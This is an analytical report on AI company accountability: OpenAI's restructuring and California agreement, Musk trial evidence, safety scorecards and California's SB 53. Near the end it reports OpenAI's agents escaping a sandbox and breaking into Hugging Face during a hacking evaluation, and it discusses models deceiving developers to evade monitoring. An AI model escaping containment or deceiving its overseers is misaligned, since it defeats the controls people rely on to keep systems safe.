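In its tax return for 2023, the nonprofit behind OpenAI, now called the OpenAI Foundation, described its mission as building AI that "safely" benefits humanity, without being constrained by a need to make money. In its return for 2024, it described the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity, with no mention of safety or money.

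Ebrahim (2026), a professor at Tufts University, drew attention to the change. In an article carried by Fortune (2026), Ebrahim took it to "explicitly signal" that OpenAI was putting profit above the safety of its products.

OpenAI did drop the word from its tax form, and it is fair to ask why, but the deletion does not show that anyone's legal duties changed. The nonprofit is bound by the mission in its certificate of incorporation, and OpenAI promised California in October 2025 that it would keep that mission. The shorter wording was not new either, since journalists were already describing OpenAI's mission in much the same terms in May 2025. Not For Private Gain, which had opposed OpenAI's original plan, later marked the company as compliant on this point.

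The returns were also a poor guide to what the nonprofit was worth. Newsday reported that the nonprofit had $23 million in assets in 2023, the latest year then available. In October 2025 OpenAI valued the foundation's stake in the business at about $130 billion, more than 5,000 times as much. Presumably the earlier return put no market value on the nonprofit's rights in the company it controlled.

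### The OpenAI Files

In June 2025 the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published *The OpenAI Files*, a website with more than 10,000 words on the company's history and leaders. According to The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the site drew on over 200 sources, including accounts from dozens of former employees. The two groups accused OpenAI of breaking safety commitments, rushing out products and silencing departing staff with restrictive exit agreements, which had become public in 2024. They also objected that directors with potential conflicts of interest were overseeing the company's restructuring.

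Nolan (2025) noted in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that much of the material in the OpenAI Files had already appeared in the press. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. TechYes' *The OpenAI Files will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works*, which reproduces an article from The Verge, lists corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters and news stories among the sources. It also describes the site's diagram of OpenAI's corporate structure as the two groups' "best guess".

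Gathering the material in one place saved other people much searching. But the 200 sources don't all provide independent confirmation, because news stories often repeat one another, and adding more sources doesn't settle some disputes. For example, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. Nolan linked the firing partly to concerns about AI safety. Stokel-Walker cites an independent review that instead blamed a breakdown in trust, and adds that people still dispute what happened.

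### A leaked letter to the attorney general

In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of its business, and its lawyers sent California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a 13-page letter defending its new plan. The letter was not a public record. Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition of California nonprofits that opposed the restructuring, forwarded it to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry.

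In the letter, OpenAI (2025) told Bonta that the nonprofit would "remain in control of the OpenAI enterprise". Obsolete compared this with the business's existing operating agreement, which put the duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Directors of the planned public benefit corporation would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit could dismiss these directors, but their legal duty would still differ from that of the managers they replaced.

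Obsolete also noticed that the letter promised the nonprofit "access" to the company's technology, which suggested a licence rather than ownership. The final agreement with California fits that reading, and it also confirmed the nonprofit's power to dismiss directors.

Obsolete also drew a weaker conclusion, that a statement by OpenAI's lawyers directly contradicted a Bloomberg report that a funding round was oversubscribed. The lawyers had written that many potential investors declined to invest because of OpenAI's unusual governance. Both could be true, because a round is oversubscribed when investors ask for more shares than the company is selling, even if many others decline to invest.

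### What OpenAI agreed with California

California Attorney General Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October 2025. It is public in full, so outsiders can compare it with what OpenAI has done since. Its most important terms concern who picks the directors and what they may consider.

The foundation's special Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but the word "sole" doesn't appear in that part of the clause, so it is unclear whether anyone else can. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, pointed out that this control does not depend on the foundation's 26% financial stake. Readers could easily confuse the two. Fortune, for instance, wrote in its article on the mission statement that the foundation had ceded "74% control",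 but 74% was the share of the equity it didn't hold.

On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than an ordinary public benefit corporation's balancing duty. It also partly addresses Obsolete's worry and resembles Not For Private Gain's earlier proposal to write the mission's priority into the company's certificate. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

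Other terms set tasks or deadlines:

- Within a year, at least one director besides the safety committee's chair must sit only on the nonprofit's board.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.
- A majority of the company's directors must be independent, as judged by the company's own board.
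- The company must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission.

Experts and advocates told CalMatters (2025) at the time that the business might still end up in charge, because nearly the same people sat on both boards. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a "substantial improvement" on the first proposal.

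### Marking OpenAI's first year

About a year later, a website called the *OpenAI Report Card* assessed how OpenAI had done. EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that Aguilar helps to lead and Bracy belongs to, almost certainly produced it. The site quotes a letter that "we" sent to Bonta in May 2026, and Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a press release about the coalition's letter of that month, has nearly the same sentence about the board. The coalition has more than 50 member organisations and had campaigned for Bonta to investigate OpenAI, so it was assessing a deal that it already thought too weak.

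Some of its marks follow from the agreement and others from what the coalition wishes were in it.

| Subject | What the agreement requires | The report card's verdict | What the agreement does not require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's board | One more director who sits only on that board | Met the minimum "but not the intent" | A majority of directors with no seat on the company's board |
| Safety committee | Resources for the nonprofit in general | OpenAI may have failed to staff the committee properly | Any particular staff for the committee |
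| Mission | The mission in the nonprofit's certificate stays the same | OpenAI "removed safety" from it | Any particular wording in tax returns |
| Safety teams | Nothing specific | OpenAI dismantled them | Keeping any existing team |
| Conflicts of interest | Policies on conflicts and a majority of independent directors | A pattern of self-dealing | A ban on deals with companies that leaders partly own |

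OpenAI met the first condition on 9 September 2026, when it appointed Paul Christiano, who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. That left two of the nonprofit's 11 directors without a seat on the company's board. The coalition complained that OpenAI had done the bare minimum at the last minute, though the appointment came several weeks before the deadline. The clause calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), which could mean someone who was already a director when the parties signed, but the coalition accepted a newcomer.

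Two of the coalition's other claims don't match the documents. It wrote that the agreement requires the foundation to staff and resource the safety committee properly, but the relevant clause puts that duty on the company and covers the nonprofit as a whole. The coalition also wrote in its summary that OpenAI had dissolved four safety groups since the restructuring, but in its longer account the closures span a period of roughly two years that began well before the agreement.

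Not For Private Gain (2026) published a more careful assessment in September, just before OpenAI appointed Christiano. Its five named authors work for two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. Of the 20 commitments they reviewed, they marked five as compliant and one as partly compliant. They could only presume compliance on eight, considered three potentially breached, and could not yet judge the other three.

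Even with the full agreement, specialists could confirm full compliance with only a quarter of its terms. The contract that gives the safety committee its approval right is private, and so is the one that governs the nonprofit's resources. OpenAI had not publicly explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision. Its first annual report, which might have filled some of these gaps, had not appeared.

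One potential breach concerns the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions. Not For Private Gain pointed to the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California has since sued over it. The break-in is evidence of poor safeguards, but it does not show what the directors considered or whether anyone had told them about the earlier warning signs.

The paper's argument about resources was better supported. It found no public evidence that the nonprofit had dedicated staff to oversee the company, although the nonprofit had announced several hires for its grantmaking. An organisation that announces some of its hires would probably have announced the others, so the inference that it had no dedicated oversight staff is one of the stronger ones drawn from gaps in OpenAI's public record.

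Evidence for one of the five confirmed commitments, the safety committee's power to delay models, came from the Musk trial. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified that it had twice made a formal request for a delay, and that its questions had led to further delays. He said nobody had pushed back. This testimony favored OpenAI, and outsiders had missed what it described as completely as they had missed the unfavorable evidence.

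### What the trial revealed

Musk wanted $150 billion in damages and a court order returning OpenAI to nonprofit status. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026). His lawyers therefore had good reason to ask how much OpenAI's leaders had gained from its shift toward business.

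Brockman testified on 4 May that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) valued the company at $852 billion, which would make his share about 3.5%. A week after Brockman's testimony, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had left the company, valued his own stake at roughly $7 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion*, 2026).

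Brockman also disclosed investments in Cerebras, which makes AI chips, and Helion, which is developing fusion power plants. Altman had also invested in both companies, and both did business with OpenAI. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026), a Reuters story, called the two men's financial ties deeper "than previously known". Those ties included Brockman's share in Altman's family office, the firm that manages Altman's wealth, according to onpagenews' *Sam Altman's Financial Links To Greg Brockman Face Scrutiny In OpenAI Trial* (2026).

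Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) described a document, shown in court on 12 May, that listed Altman's holdings in companies that had done business with OpenAI. The document listed nine holdings, valued as of the end of 2025, according to Analytics Drift. *Sam Altman has $2 billion stake in OpenAI-linked firms* (Rajan, 2026) gave the amounts for three: $1.7 billion in Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing.

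The Helion stake shows most clearly why such holdings matter. Altman owned about a third of the company, so if a contract with OpenAI added $300 million to Helion's value, he would gain about $100 million. He has said he has no direct stake in OpenAI, so he would lose very little if OpenAI paid too much. This doesn't show that OpenAI overpaid Helion, but it explains why someone other than Altman should have decided on any deal.

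Altman denied wrongdoing and said he avoided conflicts under the company's rules, Outlook Business reported. He had left Helion's board in March because Helion and OpenAI were looking to work together, according to The American Bazaar. He no longer took part in Helion's decisions, but he kept his shares. Altman also rejected Musk's claim that he had betrayed OpenAI's founding purpose (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*).

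The Cerebras deal involved more of the leadership. Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, all held shares in Cerebras, according to the report card, and OpenAI signed the contract about two months after its agreement with California. The report card put the contract at $20 billion, while The American Bazaar cited reports of more than $10 billion. EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate, Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*.

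Lawyers also produced text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives, Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott. EyesOnOpenAI thought the messages raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board. In the leaked letter a year earlier, OpenAI's lawyers had told Bonta that Microsoft had never controlled the company. The messages alone do not disprove this, because Altman could have consulted a major investor about directors without letting it choose them.

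### Shown, hinted at or missed

| Fact | Before the trial | What the court evidence added |
|---|---|---|
| Outside safety and security, directors may weigh shareholders' interests | Shown by Delaware law and the 2025 agreement | Nothing essential |
| OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner | Shown by the companies' own announcements | Little |
| Altman had stakes in companies dealing with OpenAI | Hinted at: his role at Helion was public, and the watchdogs behind *The OpenAI Files* had accused him of self-dealing | The number of companies and the value of his holdings |
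| Altman had an indirect interest in OpenAI | Hinted at by his careful denials of a "direct" stake | Confirmation that he held one through the investment firm Y Combinator |
| OpenAI leaders had invested in Cerebras | Hinted at: Cerebras had named some of them as early backers | Brockman's sworn account of his investment |
| Brockman and Sutskever held very large stakes in OpenAI | Missed, though it was known that staff owned valuable equity | The value of each stake |
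| Brockman had a share in Altman's family office | Missed | Its existence |
| Altman exchanged messages with Microsoft about the board | Missed | The messages |
| The safety committee had formally asked for two delays | Missed | Kolter's testimony |

Public records were most useful for establishing rights and duties, because a company has to write those down and usually has to file or publish some of them. The records sometimes showed that a conflict of interest existed, but almost never how large it was, because executives of a private company do not have to publish their investments. Stokel-Walker quotes Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, who said it was "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little.

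A public share sale would close part of this gap, because companies that sell shares to the US public must disclose how much of the company their directors and top executives own, along with large transactions in which those people have a material interest. Readers learned the size of the Anthropic founders' holdings from such disclosures, without a lawsuit.

The court evidence about OpenAI's leaders became public only because Musk sued and the case reached trial. Two days before the trial began, Musk texted Brockman to gauge interest in a settlement, according to a court filing described by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. If they had settled, Brockman's $30 billion stake would probably have remained undisclosed until OpenAI went public.

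The state may have known what outsiders missed. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) described a year-and-a-half investigation, and Bonta's staff saw documents that the public did not. His promise not to object depended on OpenAI having disclosed all material facts. Aguilar has argued that the trial evidence increasingly suggests OpenAI withheld some. Someone would have to compare the trial exhibits with what OpenAI gave Bonta's office to establish that.

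Readers also cannot tell from the stakes alone how OpenAI handled the conflicts of interest they created. They would need to know who took part in the decisions on Helion and Cerebras, what other suppliers had offered, and whether the directors without a stake had approved the terms. OpenAI promised California "robust" policies on conflicts of interest, but it had not disclosed the details when Not For Private Gain looked for them in September 2026.

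## Can scorecards measure whether promises are kept?

Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments by OpenAI and could confirm that the company had fully kept five. People who make scorecards attempt something similar for many companies and condense the results into a percentage or a letter grade. But most of the criteria measure something other than whether a company kept its promises, so a company's grade can rise in the same period that the company drops a promise. This happened with Anthropic's grade for its safety framework in 2026.

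### From a promise to a score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most direct attempt to check whether promises are kept. It covers all sixteen companies that accepted the White House's eight commitments and uses only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

The researchers began by splitting the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping the original wording. Much of that wording was vague, such as the commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams". They gave credit for this only if a company named such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and a startup called Inflection passed. A stricter or looser reading of "empowering" would have given a different result, so the scores partly reflect how the researchers interpreted the promises.

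They then collected company documents, with some help from an AI search tool, and two of them separately answered every question for every company. Their answers matched in 363 of 480 cases (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is less agreement than it may seem. The 117 disagreements average about seven per company, while a single answer separates OpenAI, which came first with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), from Anthropic, which came second with 24 (80%).

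The average score was 53.3%, or 16 points. The conference version gives 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its main text. The figures for model weight security conflict more seriously, with both versions giving an average of 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the main text. The higher figure can't be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five got more than two of the three available points, so the average could not exceed 20.8%.

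Many scorers also let companies respond. The Future of Life Institute sends companies a survey to fill gaps in the public record. The Foundation Model Transparency Index accepts reports from the companies, though Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that Anthropic and xAI did not submit one for the latest edition.

### Disclosure, plans and conduct

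A company can get a point on the transparency index for publishing a fact, even an embarrassing one. The index's indicators cover topics from training data to economic impact. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that in the first edition, in 2023, Meta's Llama 2 ranked first of ten models and Amazon's Titan Text ranked last. In the latest edition, from December 2025, thirteen companies averaged 40 points. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14 each.

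The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, but the drop is not a clean measure of declining openness. Stanford HAI notes that the researchers revised the indicators for the first time. They also added four companies, all of which finished in the bottom half. The six companies rated every year are a better comparison. Meta and OpenAI were first and second in 2023 and are now last and second-to-last of the six, while AI21 Labs has risen from second-to-last to first. Revised indicators can also change the order of companies, but at least some of Meta's fall reflects a real change, since it published no technical report for Llama 4.

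The index rates one flagship model per company, so it can miss what happens between major releases. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation did a smaller comparison of seven models on 21 measures of transparency. It found "documentation drift", in which companies explain less as they release more frequent updates, according to Tech Brew's *Report points to gaps in what tech companies share about AI models*.

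For its 2026 report, Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 documents to see what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models after release. The report compares the leaders with the rest of the field on four practices, but does not rank the organisations. It found that the leaders had made significant progress in sharing how people use their models, but the public still did not know how common harms and serious incidents were. The report's page rates how well the rest of the field shares usage information as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another, so that rating is unreliable.

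Safety frameworks describe what companies plan to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues rated twelve of them for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is demanding, but that doesn't fully explain the low scores, because a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would get 51%.

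Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's documented commitments may not reflect what it does. They also found that companies often use wording that is hard to breach, like the clauses on outside evaluations quoted earlier. In most frameworks, companies say they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate".

Stein-Perlman designed AI Lab Watch's scorecard, first published in 2024, to assess companies' conduct more directly. It listed actions that companies should take to prevent extreme risks and gave them credit for what public information showed they were doing. A commenter on the launch post, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, wanted OpenAI to get credit for committing 20% of its computing power to research on controlling very advanced AI. Stein-Perlman replied that OpenAI had promised only 20% of the computing power it had secured by July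 2023, spread over four years. Outsiders did not know how much that was, and it might be very little by 2027. A scorer who asked only whether OpenAI had made a major commitment to safety would have missed these details.

Stein-Perlman rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in May 2025, with seven weighted categories. By that July, AI Lab Watch (2025) gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, and no other company more than 5%. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. One commenter asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Anthropic's 27% probably means that it had done about a quarter of what was on Stein-Perlman's list, with the more important items counting more. The score is weak evidence of how likely its models are to cause a disaster. Stein-Perlman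 stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) mixes all three kinds of measure. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence on 37 indicators. Some indicators concern disclosure, such as whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models. Others concern plans, and the four companies without a safety framework got a little credit for having signed safety commitments.

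The Current Harms domain comes closest to measuring conduct. It includes safety tests by outsiders and a record of serious incidents. xAI got an F in this domain, and reviewers pointed to reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to create sexual images of minors, evidence that does not depend on what xAI chose to publish.

### What a yes or a no means

In the White House study, a company scored zero on a question if the researchers found too little public evidence for a yes. They acknowledged that this could penalise a company that kept a commitment quietly, but thought the rule was fair because the companies had made high-profile public promises and said they supported transparency.

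The rule works better for some questions than for others. Eight companies scored zero on whether they reward outsiders who report flaws in their systems. A company that offers a reward has a strong reason to advertise it, since nobody can claim a reward they haven't heard of, so those zeros probably mean that there was no suitable reward. The eleven zeros for securing model weights are much weaker evidence of poor security because, as noted earlier, a company may keep quiet about good security. The problem hardly arises on a transparency index, because a company that has published nothing has failed at what the index measures.

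A score can be far from what informed people believe, as with Google's security. A commenter on *Introducing AI Lab Watch* thought Google protected its systems better than OpenAI or Anthropic because it had far more practice. Stein-Perlman shared this impression but could not find objective criteria, based on public information, that would reflect it.

The Future of Life Institute does not grade companies on how much they invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. This is fairer to a company that has good security but keeps it secret, but it also means a company with terrible security is not marked down for it.

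Scorers could instead show what they don't know by reporting a range. Suppose a company meets five of ten criteria, fails one, and has published nothing on the other four. Its true score is between 50% and 90%. If the scorer counts missing evidence as failure, the company gets 50%, the same as a company known to have failed five. A range would be more accurate, but many companies' ranges would overlap, so the scorer could no longer produce a neat ranking.

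A "yes" score can also be misleading. Four of the 30 White House questions are about ways to identify AI-generated sound and images. Half of the sixteen companies made no models that produce either, and they got full marks because the questions did not apply to them. This added 13.3 percentage points to each of their totals.

The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other behaviour conflicted with it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, who considered Meta's broader record, called the company "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding.

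A yes on a scorecard also doesn't show that the promise changed what the company did. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but they would want to tell customers that anyway. The researchers suggested that companies report, six months after making a commitment, whether they had changed anything because of it.

### How weights change the result

Suppose a company earns 80% for disclosure and 20% for conduct. If disclosure counts for 70% of the total and conduct for 30%, the company scores 62 (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20). With the weights reversed, it scores 38. A rival with 50% on both would score 50 either way, so which company ranked higher would depend only on the weights.

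Counting every question equally can still give some promises more weight than others. In the White House study, every question counts equally, but the researchers split the commitment on public reporting into seven questions and the one on rewards for finding flaws into two. Public reporting therefore makes up 23% of the total score and rewards less than 7%, although nobody decided that public reporting was more than three times as important.

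Readers can test how much a scorecard's weights affect its ranking if its author publishes the category scores, as AI Lab Watch did. Its weights ranged from 6% for planning to 27% for risk assessment. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would get about 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%, the same order as under the original weights. If only risk assessment and sharing information about risks counted, with equal weight, Anthropic would still lead, but OpenAI (32%) would be well ahead of Google DeepMind (21%).

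Outsiders cannot fully run this test on the Future of Life Institute's index. Its reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters within a domain. The institute averages their grades for each domain, then averages the six domains, but keeps the individual grades confidential. It publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers, so readers can form their own view of a company, but they cannot work out how the panel arrived at a C+.

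### The same companies on different scorecards

The table shows how seven companies did on four scorecards. The Future of Life Institute scores companies from 0 to 4.3, where 2.0 is a C.

| Company | White House study (evidence to December 2024) | AI Lab Watch (July 2025) | Transparency index (December 2025) | Future of Life Institute (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 17% | Middle of the field | 2.28 |
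| Anthropic | 80.0% | 27% | Middle of the field | 2.66 |
| Google | 76.7% | 21% | Middle of the field | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 3% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Meta | 66.7% | 5% | 31 | 1.32 |
| IBM | 53.3% | Not rated | 95 | Not rated |
| xAI | Did not sign | 3% | 14 | 0.65 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored above Meta, and Meta above xAI, on every scorecard that rated the companies being compared. This agreement is weaker evidence than four independent judgments would be. The Future of Life Institute borrowed SaferAI's criteria and evidence for its section on safety frameworks, and used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research for another section. A mistake in a shared source could affect several scorecards.

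Microsoft's two scores differ by 70 points because they measure different things. The White House commitments include many things that a large software company does routinely, such as describing what its products should not be used for. Stein-Perlman asked about preparations for catastrophic risks, including AI systems that deliberately deceive their developers, and a company can do well on the White House commitments without having started those preparations.

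IBM did much better on the transparency index than on the White House commitments. It was the only company to give outsiders enough detail to replicate its training data, which earns credit on the index but was not something the White House asked for. The large AI companies did better on the commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places in the White House study, but the five that the transparency index rated finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

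Grades and rankings can also make small changes in score look larger than they are. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had received a C from the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI had received a C+ in the institute's previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), but its score had fallen only from 2.31 to 2.28. The 2026 index gives OpenAI a C in its table of grades but a C+ in its text. Axios also reported that Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. In the December edition, the companies in fourth to eighth place were within 0.2 points of one another, so a modest gain could move a company up several places. xAI, however, lost almost half of its score.

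### A better grade for a weaker promise

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The grades alone would have given readers a different impression.

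| Company | Grade for safety framework, December 2025 | Grade for safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |

Of the four grades, two rose and only Google DeepMind's fell. The reviewers had reasons for this: they judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, and credited it with naming an officer responsible for the policy and providing for outside review. A company can have the best plan in the industry and still have withdrawn an important promise from it.

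A grade for a company's current plan cannot show whether the company has kept its promises, because it doesn't compare the plan with the old one. Stelling and colleagues did compare versions and found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. They point out that if companies don't explain their changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

To measure whether companies keep their promises, a scorer would need a dated list of each company's promises and would have to record whether the company had kept, changed or broken each one. Researchers did roughly this for the White House commitments, which was easier because the companies could not rewrite them afterwards. It is much harder with frameworks that companies revise themselves. If a company drops a promise before it comes due, it has technically not broken it, so the scorer would have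 to decide how to count the change.

### Checking the reasoning in a test report

OpenAI got a point in the White House study for reporting safety evaluations. The point shows that OpenAI published results, but not that the results supported its conclusions. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* checked whether companies' results supported their conclusions and found that they mostly did not, as in the o3 and Claude examples described earlier.

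Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have dangerous chemical, biological or nuclear capabilities, but the only results it published were from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system had solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles and was not dangerous, but did not say what score would have indicated danger. For one group of three simulated networks, Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 had generally done better than an earlier model, which had broken into two of them.

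The way a company counts attempts can greatly change a test result. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, based on one attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, which is closer to how people use these systems, and got about 0.72. A scorer who checked only whether the company had tested for this ability would have given it the same mark both times.

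Stein-Perlman thought Google DeepMind's hacking results were low enough to suggest that its models were safe, but complained that the company had not said what result would change its conclusion. Such judgments take expertise and are hard to turn into a percentage, which may be why so few people attempt them. In 2025 AI Lab Watch described its companion site as "approximately the only analysis" of companies' tests for dangerous capabilities.

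Other experts had the same concern. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 index wrote that an explicit explanation of how a test related to the risk was "usually absent" from companies' reports.

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 panel looked at newer models than the ones in those reports. It found that the leading companies were documenting more serious attempts to draw out what their models could do, for example by testing versions that do not refuse dangerous requests. One reviewer credited Anthropic with strong tests of whether its models could do AI research on their own or deceive people. So companies seem to have addressed part of Stein-Perlman's criticism, at least in some areas.

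No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. In such a trial, one group of people attempts a task with the model's help and another attempts it without. The comparison gives a company a much better basis for judging how much a model that scores high on a biology test would help a novice make a weapon. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using the model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the grades for risk assessment fell from B to C+ at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

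The panel mainly graded whether companies followed good testing practices, and it did not publish a comparison of each conclusion in a 2026 system card with the results behind it. Its findings make it likely that some conclusions still rest on weak evidence. To find out which ones, someone would have to repeat Stein-Perlman's exercise on the newer reports.

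## Can a published promise be enforced? Safety frameworks under California law

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish a model card until April. British lawmakers complained that the delay broke promises about openness that Google had made at the Seoul summit in 2024, but they had no law to enforce. The Seoul text set no deadline for reporting on a new model, and Google could argue that the real launch came later because it had labelled the March release "experimental".

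Under California's SB 53, a large developer that did the same today could face a penalty of up to $1 million. But each company still writes most of its own rules, so the first disputes under the law have largely been about what a company meant by the rules it wrote.

### What a large developer must publish

The law covers developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws. That is about 170 times the computation that AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024. The main duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must:

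- publish a safety framework and comply with it
- publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time they release it, with summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators
- send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use in-house, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days of discovering them, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury
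- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, how they manage them, and whether they follow their framework.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. A risk counts only if the model would contribute to the harm by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

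The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the security of model weights. The law sets no threshold and requires no particular safeguard. A company may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule, and explain the change a few weeks later.

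Companies can still dispute when a new report is due. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, describes Google's update to the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3 on 12 February 2026. Google's framework promised new evaluations after a material increase in performance. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model applied, and later said it had run more. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

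Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, people used a frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. The timing and the scores make this plausible, but only Google's records could confirm which model was running.

### Secrecy, penalties and who can sue

SB 53 kept the broad trade secret exemption that Hattingh criticised, as well as the exemptions for security and public safety. Companies that redact a document must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore check a redaction later, though ordinary readers could not.

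The incident reports and the summaries about in-house models are exempt from California's public records law, so the public cannot use that law to obtain them. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 also exposed a gap in the incident rules. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in because the law covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

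However, the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during an evaluation only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply. The lawyer would still have to show that the models used deception and that the catastrophic risk was materially greater.

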